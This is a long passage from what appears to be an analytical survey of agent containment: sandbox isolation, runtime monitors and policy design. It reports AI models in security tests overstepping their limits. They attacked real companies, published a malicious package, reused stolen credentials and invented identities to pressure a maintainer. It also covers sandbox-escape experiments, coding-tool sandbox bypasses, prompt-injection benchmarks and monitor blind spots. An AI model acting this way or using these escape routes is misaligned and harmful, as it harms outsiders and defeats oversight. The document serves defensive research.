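Anthropic responded to OpenAI's disclosure by reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs, and reported the results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August it found a fourth incident in transcripts the review had missed, and a later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity. An outside partner, Irregular, had built all the test environments involved, and a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the environments connected to the internet.

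- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the test's fictional target. It obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of production data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's infrastructure.
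- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.
- In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

In the first three incidents, the models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. Anthropic had reached two of the affected companies by July 30, and neither had noticed the intrusion, so their monitoring did not make up for the lack of a closed boundary.

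In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It changed its view in September, after finding that the models had dismissed good evidence that the internet was real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. In a simulation based on the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time, which is still far too often for an operator to rely on the model alone.

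Both explanations can be true, since the models' conduct would not have mattered without an open connection. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. An engineer could have checked the isolation before each test by trying to reach an outside website from inside the sandbox, which takes a few minutes and requires no new research.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker could. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

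In the most serious case, the agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it says that harm was sometimes narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being careful.

The agents ran in virtual machines, and none tried to break out or attack AISI's own systems. The sandbox protected the institute but not the outsiders. The activity lasted from July 25 to 28, when general security monitoring detected data leaving through the Tor anonymity network. Staff then ended every run within an hour. As at OpenAI, some agents had a task that seemed impossible within its limits, but others misbehaved even when they had the information they needed.

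These cases offer some evidence about where containment fails, but poor evidence about how often ordinary agents attack outsiders, because they all come from tests that switched off some safeguards and asked a model to hack something. Only OpenAI's agents had to defeat the isolation, and they did so mainly through a service that was meant to be reachable. An operator can learn more from mapping every route out of a sandbox than from replacing a container with a VM.

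However, a deployed agent often needs a connection. The checkout agent must reach the cloud provider to restart the service. The shop can block every other destination, but it still has to decide what the agent may ask the cloud provider to do.

### Getting around a coding tool's sandbox

Several companies that sell security products or services tested the isolation itself in 2026. They have an interest in finding problems, but their reports give enough detail to judge some of the results.

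Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, describe seven ways around the boundaries of four coding tools: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. They work for Pillar Security, which sells a product for monitoring such tools. In most cases the agent wrote a file it was allowed to write, without breaking its sandbox, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran the file or loaded it as configuration.

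When a developer opens a project, code editors often read settings from its folder and start helper programs that those settings name. That was reasonable when the developer had written or chosen the settings, but if a sandboxed agent can change them, the editor becomes a confused deputy. The suspected route in the Cline attack, through shared build files, is similar.

Other flaws came from weak rules. One sandbox blocked only the operations on a list of dangerous ones, so any operation missing from the list remained available. One tool approved commands by name, although a harmless-sounding command can change files when run with certain options. Three of the tools let the agent contact a container service that had much more control over the machine than the agent did.

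The vendors fixed five of the seven problems. Google accepted the two in Antigravity as valid but lowered their severity rating because it considered them hard to exploit. Cohen and colleagues found the flaws themselves and do not report how often an agent would find them unaided. The findings show that the tools' designers drew the boundary in the wrong place, but they do not show that more capable models are defeating sandboxes.

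### Trying to break the sandbox directly

Two other tests measured what a model could do when told to escape. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes an experiment with GPT-5.6-Cyber on one engineer's development machine. The agent had full use of a standard QEMU virtual machine and had to read a file on the host. After each success, the engineer updated the software and let the agent try again. The harness ran on the host so that the agent could keep working if the VM crashed, and the engineer could check afterwards whether it had cheated.

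Help Net Security's *AI agents escape significantly less once you close the door* (2026) is a sponsored article by Arnaud Fanthomme of the security company Escape. Fanthomme tested four Claude models in 11 containers over 63 runs, each with the same prompt and a $2 budget. Nine containers had a configuration mistake, and the other two had none that Fanthomme knew of. He told the models to get out and read a file on the host, but not how to do it.

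| Test | Isolation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits | VM on an outdated kernel | Host crashed after about an hour |
| Trail of Bits | VM after a kernel update | Agent escaped through flaws that developers had already fixed |
| Trail of Bits | VM with QEMU and its network library rebuilt from the latest source | Agent escaped, partly through three previously unknown flaws |
| Trail of Bits | Firecracker | Host crashed, but the agent did not escape |
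| Escape | Eight containers with configuration mistakes | Three models escaped from all eight, and the cheapest from five |
| Escape | A container with a subtler mistake | Only Opus 5.5 escaped |
| Escape | Hardened standard container | No model escaped |
| Escape | Hardened container with gVisor | No model escaped |

Trail of Bits counts three escapes, but in the first one, the agent only crashed the host. The engineer thinks the agent would have escaped with more work, which is plausible because it later escaped from two better-maintained versions.

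Configuration mistakes give an agent the easiest way out of a container. The least capable model escaped from each of the five easiest containers on its first try, in under four minutes and for less than 30 cents. An operator who leaves such a mistake in place should assume that almost any current agent could escape if it tried.

The results for the two hardened containers are encouraging, but the evidence is much weaker. The published run counts imply about 12 attempts across both. Even if the true chance of escape were 22 percent per attempt, all 12 would fail about one time in twenty. The attempts were also short. A $2 budget is enough to find an obvious weakness, but Trail of Bits let its agent work for around 12 hours at a time, long enough to study source code and build an exploit from several flaws.

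The two tests don't show that a hardened container is stronger than a VM, because they used different models and budgets. Nobody gave GPT-5.6-Cyber 12 hours against Escape's hardened containers. A container is normally weaker than a VM because it shares the host's kernel.

The Trail of Bits experiment involved one machine and no repeated trials, so it cannot provide a success rate. The host also had some processor protections turned off. The agent tried to exploit this, but the method was too unreliable and was not part of the final escape.

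The details still support two established practices. One is to remove features nobody needs. The agent couldn't use a flaw in QEMU's display code because the engineer had turned off the display, and the only VM it couldn't escape was Firecracker, which has very few features to attack. A separate set of access rules stopped an attack through the printing service.

The other practice is fast patching. The second attempt succeeded because the engineer's version of Linux still contained flaws that Linux's developers had already fixed. One of those fixes was never labelled as a security fix, so it didn't receive the usual warning. On July 19, OpenAI's agents similarly escaped a container by adapting a public exploit for a recent kernel flaw. Agents can read every published fix and work out what was wrong with the old code, so the delay between publishing a fix and installing it has become more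 dangerous.

Firecracker did not fully protect the host either. The agent crashed the whole machine through kernel flaws, all of which developers had fixed in newer versions. A restart would be enough if the host ran only the agent, but the crash would do harm if the host also ran a hospital's scheduling system. An operator of a critical system should therefore run agents on separate hardware, even if nobody has shown that the agents can escape.

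### A smaller boundary, with proofs

More testing and patching will remove flaws, but nobody can know how many remain. An alternative is to make the isolating software very small and prove mathematically that it is free of certain kinds of flaws. This was Anderson's third requirement for a reference monitor.

The best-known example is seL4, a kernel with under 10,000 lines of C. In 2009, its developers completed a computer-checked proof that the code behaves exactly as its formal specification requires. They assumed that the processor, the compiler and a small amount of low-level code worked correctly, and later proofs removed some of these assumptions.

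seL4's developers estimate that the proof took about 20 person-years. Firecracker had about 50,000 lines of code in 2020, according to its developers at Amazon. At seL4's rate, a proof for that much code would take more than 100 person-years, and it would not cover KVM or the rest of the Linux kernel, which Firecracker also needs.

Language models may reduce this effort, because they can write machine-checkable proofs. A separate, much simpler program checks each proof, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. People still have to confirm that the proven statement is the one they care about.

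A software proof usually shows something narrower than "this software is secure". For example, a proof might show that single-threaded programs built from a certain library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This is far stronger than testing, which can try only some of those inputs. But the proof doesn't cover longer inputs or multiple threads, and a program without memory errors can still give the wrong user access to a file.

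Isolation software needs proof that it has no memory errors and proof that it grants only the correct access. The Trail of Bits agent used a memory error in a network library, which copied data from beyond the end of a packet. It also used a flaw that made KVM keep using an outdated record of which memory the guest could access. Proving that KVM's own code has no memory errors might not rule out this second flaw, because the code could run without crashing and still grant the wrong access. Ruling it out would require a specification of correct access and a proof that KVM always follows it, even with many processors running at once. Doing this for a complete system for running VMs is a much larger task than ruling out memory errors in one library.

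Even a perfect proof would have prevented few of the incidents above. Anthropic's and AISI's agents used open connections. OpenAI's agents mainly used a package server, and a proven kernel underneath would still have run the server's flawed code as written. Most of Pillar's cases depended on editors and other programs outside the sandbox. An operator would also need to know that the proven version was running, which attestation could confirm.

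Proofs are most useful where the boundary is already simple. If an agent runs in a small VM on its own machine, with one narrow connection to the outside, its isolation depends on little code. Engineers could realistically prove important properties of that code and of the program that handles the connection. Proofs are much less useful to a developer who wants an agent to work inside a normal editor, with a browser and a package manager.

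### A test of whether isolation is keeping up

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) introduced an open benchmark of containers with planted weaknesses, from configuration mistakes to kernel flaws. A second sandbox surrounds each container, so an agent that gets out is still contained. The models found and exploited planted weaknesses. Because these were known kinds of flaws, the results don't show how long a well-maintained sandbox would last against an agent looking for new ones.

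A better test would use the isolation that operators rely on: a hardened container, gVisor and Firecracker, each fully patched and with a working package server and firewall. Evaluators would run every major new model against them with the model's safeguards off. The agents would have days to work and would not be limited to a $2 budget. Some would be able to share notes, because OpenAI's agents did. Evaluators would record crashes, escapes to the host and unauthorised network access separately, since one can happen without the others.

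Some copies should contain a planted flaw. If the agents miss these flaws, their failure to find any in the other copies might only mean that they did not try hard enough.

No feasible number of runs could certify a sandbox as safe. If agents escape at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour of work, the chance of at least one escape in $T$ hours is

$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda T}$$

A test with no escapes in 1,000 hours would show with 95 percent confidence that $\lambda$ is below about 0.003. At that rate, 1,200 agents working for ten hours each, or 12,000 hours in total, would produce about 36 escapes. To show with the same confidence that even one escape in those 12,000 hours was unlikely, with an expected number below 0.01, evaluators would need about 3.6 million hours without an escape. The formula also assumes that escapes are independent, but once one agent has found a flaw, every agent it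 can communicate with may use it.

The trend in escape times would be more informative than any single result. Evaluators should keep one copy of each sandbox unchanged and update another before every round. Agents will probably escape from the unchanged copy faster each time, as models improve and the sandbox's flaws become public. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws, and they are keeping up if the time to escape from the updated copy stays the same or grows over several generations of models. If that time shrinks, operators will have to shorten each run, remove anything valuable that the agent could reach, or keep the newest models away from critical systems.

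## Can every action be checked before it runs?

*Runtime enforcement* means checking each of an agent's requests, such as a call to the cloud provider, before it takes effect. Intercepting requests is easy because the harness has to run every tool. Judging them is harder because a request's effect may depend on what the agent did earlier, what a script contains or what the user meant. A few lines of ordinary code can make some of these judgements, but nobody knows how to make others reliably.

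### What happens around each tool call

Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, proposes an open specification for systems that do this. Suppose the checkout agent proposes to replace the database password in the middle of a busy afternoon. A system built to the specification would handle the request in five steps:

1. It intercepts the call before any tool runs.
2. It gathers context, including the engineer's original request, the data the agent has read and the actions it has already taken.
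3. It evaluates the call against the company's policy and the purpose of the task.
4. It permits the call, refuses it, alters it, suspends it until more information arrives, or asks a person to authorise it.
5. It records the call, the context, the decision and the outcome in a log that reveals later tampering.

In this case the system would probably suspend the call. Replacing a password can be legitimate maintenance, but it isn't part of a request to repair the checkout. Errico would always refuse a short list of actions, such as deleting a production database. For most others, the decision depends on context. For example, an agent that normally may not delete records can do so if the user has asked it to clear test data.

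The specification describes what a system must do and leaves the method to whoever builds it. One vendor might use fixed rules to decide whether an action fits the task, while another uses a language model. Both products could follow the same five steps yet offer very different protection.

### What a monitor can guarantee

In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out what a monitor can guarantee if it can only watch a program's steps and halt the program. Such a monitor can enforce only *safety properties*, which are rules that something bad never happens. These rules meet three conditions:

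- Each run obeys or breaks the rule by itself, whatever happens in other possible runs.
- A run that breaks the rule has done so after some finite number of steps.
- Nothing the program does afterwards can repair the breach.

"Never delete the database" meets all three. "Eventually restore the checkout" does not, because an agent that has not restored it yet may still do so. Halting the agent would only ensure that it fails. A halting monitor can therefore prevent harmful actions but cannot make an agent finish its work.

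Information flow fails the first condition. Whether a status message reveals something about a password depends on what the agent would have written if the password had been different, but the monitor observes only one run. Schneider points out that monitors meant to stop information flow enforce a stricter rule, which also forbids some harmless runs.

The *ClawLess* rule, which allows no network access after the agent has read a secret file, is a stricter rule of this kind. Schneider uses a close relative of it to introduce *security automata*, which are simple machines that keep track of what a program has done. This one needs two states, clean and exposed:

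$$\text{clean} \xrightarrow{\ \text{read a secret file}\ } \text{exposed} \qquad\qquad \text{exposed} \xrightarrow{\ \text{use the network}\ } \text{halt}$$

Every other action leaves the state as it was. The table follows the checkout agent through a short run.

| Step | Proposed action | State before | Verdict | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the error log | Clean | Permit | Clean |
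| 2 | Ask the cloud provider for the service's status | Clean | Permit | Clean |
| 3 | Read a configuration file that contains a password | Clean | Permit | Exposed |
| 4 | Correct the memory limit in a local copy | Exposed | Permit | Exposed |
| 5 | Ask the cloud provider for the service's status | Exposed | Halt | None |

Steps 2 and 5 are the same request, and one bit of memory is enough to tell them apart.

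The guarantee holds only if the monitor recognises every way to read a secret file and every way to use the network. Schneider warns that a system may have many ways to send a message, some of them deep inside it. An agent with a shell can use any of them, so complete mediation is hard to achieve.

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker later studied monitors that can suppress a program's actions or insert new ones, as well as halt the program (*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, 2005). Such a monitor can hold back a series of actions while the program continues as if they had run, then release them once the whole series turns out to be valid. Databases handle transactions in much the same way.

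An editing monitor can enforce rules that a halting monitor cannot, such as "a test must follow every configuration change". A run breaks this rule once the change is made and obeys it again after the test. A halting monitor would have to forbid the change or risk leaving it untested, but an editing monitor can keep the change in a draft until the test has run.

Ligatti and colleagues also identify the limit of this method. A monitor cannot wait for the reply to an email before deciding whether to send it, because the reply comes only after the email is sent. Similarly, when the checkout agent asks the cloud provider to restart a live service, the monitor has to decide whether to allow the request before it leaves.

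### Fixed rules for every call

The simplest designs check each call when the agent proposes it. One, AgentSpec, lets an operator write rules that block, log or redirect certain actions. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, August 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that AgentSpec evaluates each rule in milliseconds.

A check at this point can go out of date before the action runs. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) groups AgentSpec with other tools that check proposals, and notes that researchers have built a benchmark for attacks on the gap between check and use. The gap can also cause accidents. An agent might get permission to delete an idle server, then delete it just after a colleague moves live traffic to it.

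*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) takes more context into account. Before deployment, a language model drafts rules from tool descriptions, ordinary tasks and past attacks. The Z3 solver then searches for any combination of facts under which the rules would permit something that a stated security requirement forbids. Administrators review the rules, which then stay fixed.

While the agent runs, ActGov turns each proposed tool call into a record of facts, each with a limited set of possible values. Ordinary code fills in some facts, such as whether the agent still needs an approval, and a language model fills in others, such as whether an email address came from the user or from an untrusted web page. ActGov then applies fixed rules to the record and allows the call only if the task permits that tool and no rule forbids the action.

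Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov on two benchmarks that hide prompt injections in the material an agent reads. AgentDojo has tasks in areas such as email, banking and travel. AgentDyn's tasks are more open-ended, and the agent often has to learn what to act on from that same material. Each cell in the table gives the percentage without any defence, then with ActGov.

| Benchmark | Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
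|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Qwen3.6-flash | 85.7 → 71.4 | 85.7 → 67.3 | 6.9 → 0 |
| AgentDojo | MiniMax-M2.5 | 85.7 → 73.5 | 85.7 → 70.0 | 3.1 → 0 |
| AgentDojo | DeepSeek-v4-pro | 87.8 → 75.5 | 83.9 → 71.3 | 6.1 → 0 |
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o mini | 65.3 → 61.2 | 69.0 → 60.6 | 3.6 → 0 |
| AgentDyn | Qwen3.6-flash | 66.7 → 66.7 | 65.0 → 58.6 | 4.6 → 0.4 |
| AgentDyn | MiniMax-M2.5 | 65.0 → 61.7 | 62.5 → 54.6 | 3.6 → 0.4 |
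| AgentDyn | DeepSeek-v4-pro | 76.7 → 60.0 | 72.9 → 51.1 | 8.6 → 0.7 |
| AgentDyn | GPT-4o mini | 46.7 → 43.3 | 41.4 → 34.3 | 11.1 → 0.7 |

ActGov stopped nearly every attack, but task completion fell by up to 17 percentage points when there was no attack. Whether ActGov is worth using depends on how common attacks are and how much harm they do. If one task in 1,000 contained an injection, then in the table's worst case, DeepSeek on AgentDyn, ActGov would prevent about 8 successful attacks per 100,000 tasks and make about 16,700 more tasks fail. ActGov would be worthwhile only if a successful attack did as much harm as roughly 2,100 failed tasks. That might be true at a power company, but probably not at a travel agency. The estimate is rough because AgentDyn has only 60 user tasks, and the loss amounts to ten of them.

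Progent, a simpler system that restricts which tools and arguments an agent may use, sometimes did better than ActGov. With DeepSeek on AgentDojo, agents using Progent completed 81.6 percent of tasks when not under attack, compared with 75.5 percent for ActGov. Attacks on agents using Progent succeeded 0.8 percent of the time. On AgentDyn, however, Progent's completion rate fell to 21.7 percent.

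ActGov's rules also work poorly on tasks unlike the ones they came from. When Zhang and colleagues applied the AgentDojo rules to AgentDyn, DeepSeek completed only 10 percent of tasks when it was not under attack. No attack succeeded, but an agent that completes so few tasks is easy to secure. An operator therefore needs rules written for the work at hand, and it is unclear where those would come from for open-ended tasks.

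### Fixing the plan before reading anything

In another design, a model plans the steps before the agent reads any untrusted text. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced the best-known version, CaMeL, in 2025. Suppose an engineer wants to send an incident report to whoever is on call this week. One model, which sees only this request, writes a short program that looks up the rota, finds the address and sends the report. A second model, which has no tools, reads the rota and returns an address. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It labels every value with its sources and checks each tool call against the policy before making it.

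A malicious line in the rota might still make the second model return the wrong address, but it cannot add a step that deletes the database, because the first model finished writing the program before the second model read the rota. The labels also help with the wrong address, because a policy can forbid sending a confidential report to an address taken from a document that outsiders can edit.

FIDES, from researchers at Microsoft, lets the planning model choose steps as it goes. It labels data by secrecy and trustworthiness, and it can store an untrusted result in a variable that the model passes to a tool without reading. This reduces label explosion, because text the model never reads does not affect the label on everything it writes afterwards.

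A fixed plan suits a task whose steps are known in advance, but the agent repairing the checkout has to read the logs to find out what needs fixing. The results for CaMeL in the test by Zhang and colleagues fit this concern. Without an attack, agents using CaMeL completed 18 to 31 percent of AgentDojo tasks, depending on the model, and none of the AgentDyn tasks. However, the researchers had adapted CaMeL to their own set-up, which may explain part of the poor result.

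### Running the command in a disposable copy

For shell commands that launch other programs, *Tether* proposes running the command first and deciding afterwards whether to keep the result. The November 2026 paper, by Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, is mainly from Google and Google DeepMind.

Tether runs each command on a temporary layer over the file system and traces its requests to the operating system. If the policy permits everything the command did, Tether copies the changes to the real files. Otherwise it discards them. This is the editing monitor that Ligatti and colleagues described, applied to a shell. Tether handles network traffic differently because a command may need a reply before it can continue. A proxy holds each outgoing request, checks it against what the command has done so far, and then forwards or drops it.

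The two-state automaton stores one fact about the whole run, while Tether keeps a label for every file and another for the model's context. In the paper's main example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a sensitive inventory into the same file, and then uploads the report again. The copy gives the report the inventory's label, so Tether permits the first upload and blocks the second, although the commands are identical. The agent can still upload other files, because the copy did not bring the inventory's contents into the model's context. The automaton would have had to cut off all network access.

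The labels are conservative. If a script reads one file and then writes another, the second file gets the first one's label even if the contents are unrelated. A text search across the whole disk counts as reading every secret file on it.

Sistla and colleagues wrote a policy with 24 rules and used the proof checker Lean to verify seven guarantees about it, including that data labelled secret never leaves the local machine or network. The proofs cover runs of any length, but only for a simplified list of 11 kinds of action, such as read, copy and upload. They also assume that Tether correctly translates operating-system requests into these actions, which the researchers could test but not prove. The researchers had an agent attack Tether and fixed the gaps it found, including one involving hard links, which give a file a second name. Over three versions, the attacks' success rate fell from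 40 percent to zero.

They then replayed recorded runs from a system administration benchmark and a software engineering benchmark. For comparison, they used Auto Mode, a model-based monitor in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge.

| Benchmark | Monitor | Harmful runs blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 199 of 199 | 2.3% |
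| MonitoringBenchHonest | Auto Mode, default rules | 173 of 199 | 35.3% |
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 164 of 199 | 14.7% |
| LinuxArena | Tether | 145 of 145 | 5.0% |
| LinuxArena | Auto Mode, default rules | 142 of 145 | 5.7% |
| LinuxArena | Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 143 of 145 | 1.7% |

Tether's perfect score covers only runs in which it can follow every action. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2 percent of the runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1 percent of those in LinuxArena need someone or something to judge their content. For example, an agent might add malicious code to a file it is allowed to edit, which breaks no rule about where data may go. Another 36.3 percent of runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 71.5 percent in LinuxArena involve databases or background processes, which Tether can block but cannot yet follow. Blocking them would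 not help the shop much, because its checkout service depends on a database.

A replay also cannot show whether the agent would have finished its task some other way after a refusal, so these tests give no completion rate to compare with ActGov's. Speed is largely unknown for both systems. Sistla and colleagues acknowledge that their tracing tool slowed the experiments significantly, while Zhang and colleagues measured completion and attack success but not time. None of the 38 studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed reports how much enforcement delays a whole task.

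### The verifier tax

Dantas and colleagues use the term *verifier tax* for a gap between blocking harmful actions and completing tasks safely. The finding comes from one study, in which a verifier intercepted up to 94 percent of forbidden actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both correctly and within the rules. According to the survey, this happens because a blocked agent looks for another unsafe route.

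The original study weakly supports this explanation. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) gave two small open-weight models airline and retail customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. Each model acted as both agent and verifier, with different instructions for each role. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, then the percentage completed without breaking a rule.

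| Model | Domain | No verifier | With a verifier that had the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Airline | 22.7, safely 0.0 | 23.3, safely 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Shop | 21.2, safely 0.0 | 21.5, safely 0.6 |
| GLM-4-9B | Airline | 28.7, safely 0.7 | 25.3, safely 4.7 |
| GLM-4-9B | Shop | 4.9, safely 2.6 | 5.5, safely 2.9 |

These agents almost never completed a task safely without the verifier either, so the verifier did not cause the low rate. It seems to have helped a little in one setting.

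Most of the violations were invented identifiers. In one run, a customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent looked up a "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the test system accepted it. An audit found invented data in 93.7 percent of GPT-OSS-20B's runs in the shop. The verifier therefore cannot have stopped 94 percent of all violations there, and it probably failed to recognise most of the invented data. A fixed rule might do better by requiring every identifier to appear in something the customer or a tool supplied earlier. Sah and colleagues proposed such a rule but did not test it.

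They use "verifier tax" mainly for the extra computation. Their design used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as a plain agent. But it added a planning stage as well as the verifier, so the verifier accounts for only part of the increase.

The survey rates the certainty of its evidence for the verifier tax as very low. It also describes Agent-C, a system that replaces forbidden actions with permitted ones and that increased the number of tasks completed in its developers' evaluation. This fits the theory, since a monitor that can only halt an agent cannot help it finish. The verifier tax may therefore result more from weak agents and from monitors that block actions without replacing them than from enforcement in general.

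### When the 1 percent calculation misleads

A deterministic check always returns the same result for the same facts, but a model-based check may not. Auto Mode sometimes produced different results for the same run on a second pass. If harmful attempts are independent, a monitor that misses 1 percent of them has a 63 percent chance of letting at least one of 100 through.

A monitor's misses are seldom independent across attempts, so the true risk can be much lower or much higher than independence would imply. Suppose a monitor always misses 1 percent of attack types and always catches the rest. An attacker who picks one type at random and repeats it 100 times has a 1 percent chance of success, while one who knows which types the monitor misses succeeds on the first attempt.

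Auto Mode appears to have such a blind spot. It did not detect attacks hidden inside scripts in either configuration. With its default rules, it blocked 91.6 percent of harmful runs across the two benchmarks, but that average would be of little use to an operator facing an attacker who uses scripts.

The risk also depends on what happens after a refusal. If the operator ends the run at the first refusal, a harmful action gets through only if the monitor misses the first attempt, which is a 1 percent chance. The operator loses this advantage if the harness returns the refusal to the model and lets it try again, or if outsiders can start as many runs as they like. With an agent like Cline's issue sorter, anyone could start 100 runs by filing 100 bug reports, and the risk would return to 63 percent.

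Independence also matters when operators combine monitors. Two monitors that each miss 1 percent would together miss 1 in 10,000 if their errors were unrelated. Two language models may well share blind spots, and the τ-bench study used the same model as agent and verifier. Combining a model with a fixed rule works better than combining it with another model because a rule and a model tend to fail for different reasons. Tether can catch a script that leaks a secret, and a model may detect malicious code in a file that Tether lets the agent edit.

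Fixed rules can also fail, because an attacker may be able to falsify the facts they rely on. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded runs through MonPoly, a program that checks rules about past events. One kind of rule checked where a value, such as the payee of a transfer, had come from. Planting a single line in the record defeated a simple version of this rule in 94 to 99 percent of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The researchers prevented this attack by tying each value to the particular lookup that produced it.

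### What a convincing test would need

Current benchmarks often lack the history that the better rules depend on. Kekatos and colleagues also tried five general rules, such as requiring approval before an agent deletes something. On GPT-4o in AgentDojo, the rules flagged 70.1 percent of successful attacks, but also 29.3 percent of all harmless runs and 79.2 percent of harmless banking runs. The recordings contained no approvals, so the rules flagged every deletion or payment. Kekatos and colleagues propose a twelve-field format for recording the missing information in future benchmarks.

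A monitor is also more likely to wrongly block a longer task. Tether blocked 4.7 percent of harmless runs overall. If real jobs were ten times as long as these runs, and false alarms were independent, about 38 percent of harmless jobs would be blocked at least once.

A convincing test would use live agents on repairs and migrations that take hours, in copies of real systems with databases and background services. Evaluators would set the rules before anyone saw the tasks, then run every task with and without enforcement. Attackers would know the rules and get many attempts. The results should include how many tasks the agents completed correctly and within the rules, how many attacks succeeded, how long the work took, and how often the agents had to ask a person. The test would need about 1,500 tasks in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in completion from 60 to 55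 percent.

Operators could rely on something close to Anderson's reference monitor for most of the agents' work if agents completed nearly as many tasks with enforcement as without it, and if attackers succeeded only with actions whose content no fixed rule could judge. If completion fell as far as DeepSeek's did on AgentDyn, or staff had to keep switching rules off to get work done, this kind of enforcement would be practical only for narrow jobs with predictable steps.

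## Can the right policy be written for an open-ended task?

A monitor enforces whatever policy it has, including a wrong one. Suppose a bank caps its agent's transfers at $5,000 in total. Dogwood, a policy language that AWS released in 2026, can add up past transfers and block the one that would exceed the cap. But whoever writes the rule has to choose whether it adds up requests or responses, a difference of one word. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) explains that three simultaneous transfers of $2,000 all get past a rule that adds up responses, because none has finished when the monitor checks. A rule that adds up requests blocks the third.

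Someone who writes a policy for an agent often knows less about what they want than the bank did. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent has no fixed program to study for the permissions it needs. The only guide is a request in ordinary language, which may change as the work proceeds.

### One comment on GitLab

Their example is a user who tells a browser agent to "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". The browser is logged in as the user, so the agent could do anything the user can do on GitLab. The task needs only three rules:

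1. Allow the agent to open issue 745.
2. Allow it to write in that issue's comment box.
3. Deny everything else in GitLab and in the user's browser session.

Nobody could have written these rules before the user made the request, because they depend on the issue's number. Rule 2 also limits where the agent may write but not what it may write. The user would probably accept "This is finished, thanks" but not a comment containing a password. A stricter rule could specify the exact text, but then the agent could not choose its own wording.

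The user then asks the agent to summarise the issue. By now the agent's context may contain comments from strangers. The two tasks need different permissions:

$$P_{\text{comment}} = \{\text{open 745},\ \text{write comment on 745}\} \qquad P_{\text{summary}} = \{\text{open 745}\}$$

If the system adds new permissions to the old ones, the agent can still post comments in the user's name while it reads text written by strangers, and an instruction planted in that text could make it post one. The system should therefore withdraw the permission to comment.

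Widening a policy is harder. If issue 745 turns out to depend on another issue, the agent needs permission to open that one too. The user never mentioned the second issue, and the only reason to grant the permission is a sentence in untrusted text. An attacker could write a similar sentence to send the agent to a confidential issue.

One solution is to clear the agent's context and derive a new policy from the new request alone. Christodorescu and colleagues consider this secure, but the agent loses what it has learned. If the user typed "summarise it for me", the system could not determine what "it" referred to.

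The alternative is to change the policy while the untrusted text is still there. The researchers leave open how to do this securely, but they want policy languages in which a program can determine how a new rule changes the agent's overall privileges. Cedar, the AWS language that Dogwood extends, already allows this. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a shop that blocks bulk discounts on limited-edition products, until an administrator changes the rule to block them only when the order also exceeds 200 units. An order for 73 units now gets the discount, so the extra condition makes the policy more permissive, although it looks stricter. Cedar's analysis detects this.

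An operator could therefore let a system narrow an agent's policy automatically but require approval to widen it. However, the analysis cannot show whether the user would want the wider policy, and it does not work on Dogwood's rules about past events, such as the transfer cap.

### When a policy matches a request

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes a standard for a correct policy, called *mutual entailment*: the original text and the policy derived from it should always give the same verdict on an action. Write $N$ for the text, $P$ for the policy and $S$ for the set of states that the system can reach. Then for every state $s$ in $S$ and every action $a$:

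$$N \text{ permits } a \text{ in } s \iff P \text{ permits } a \text{ in } s$$

A policy has to be judged both on whether it grants too much and on whether it blocks legitimate work. If only one of these were tested, a useless policy that denies everything or allows everything could pass.

A program can compare two formal policies because each has an exact meaning. Comparing a policy with a sentence first requires deciding what the sentence permits in each state. For example, some teams would expect "comment that we're done" to also permit the agent to close the issue, and others would object. A model can decide, but its answer is only probably right, so the check has the same weakness as any other model-based check. The paper therefore relaxes the standard in three ways, each of which is an open research problem.

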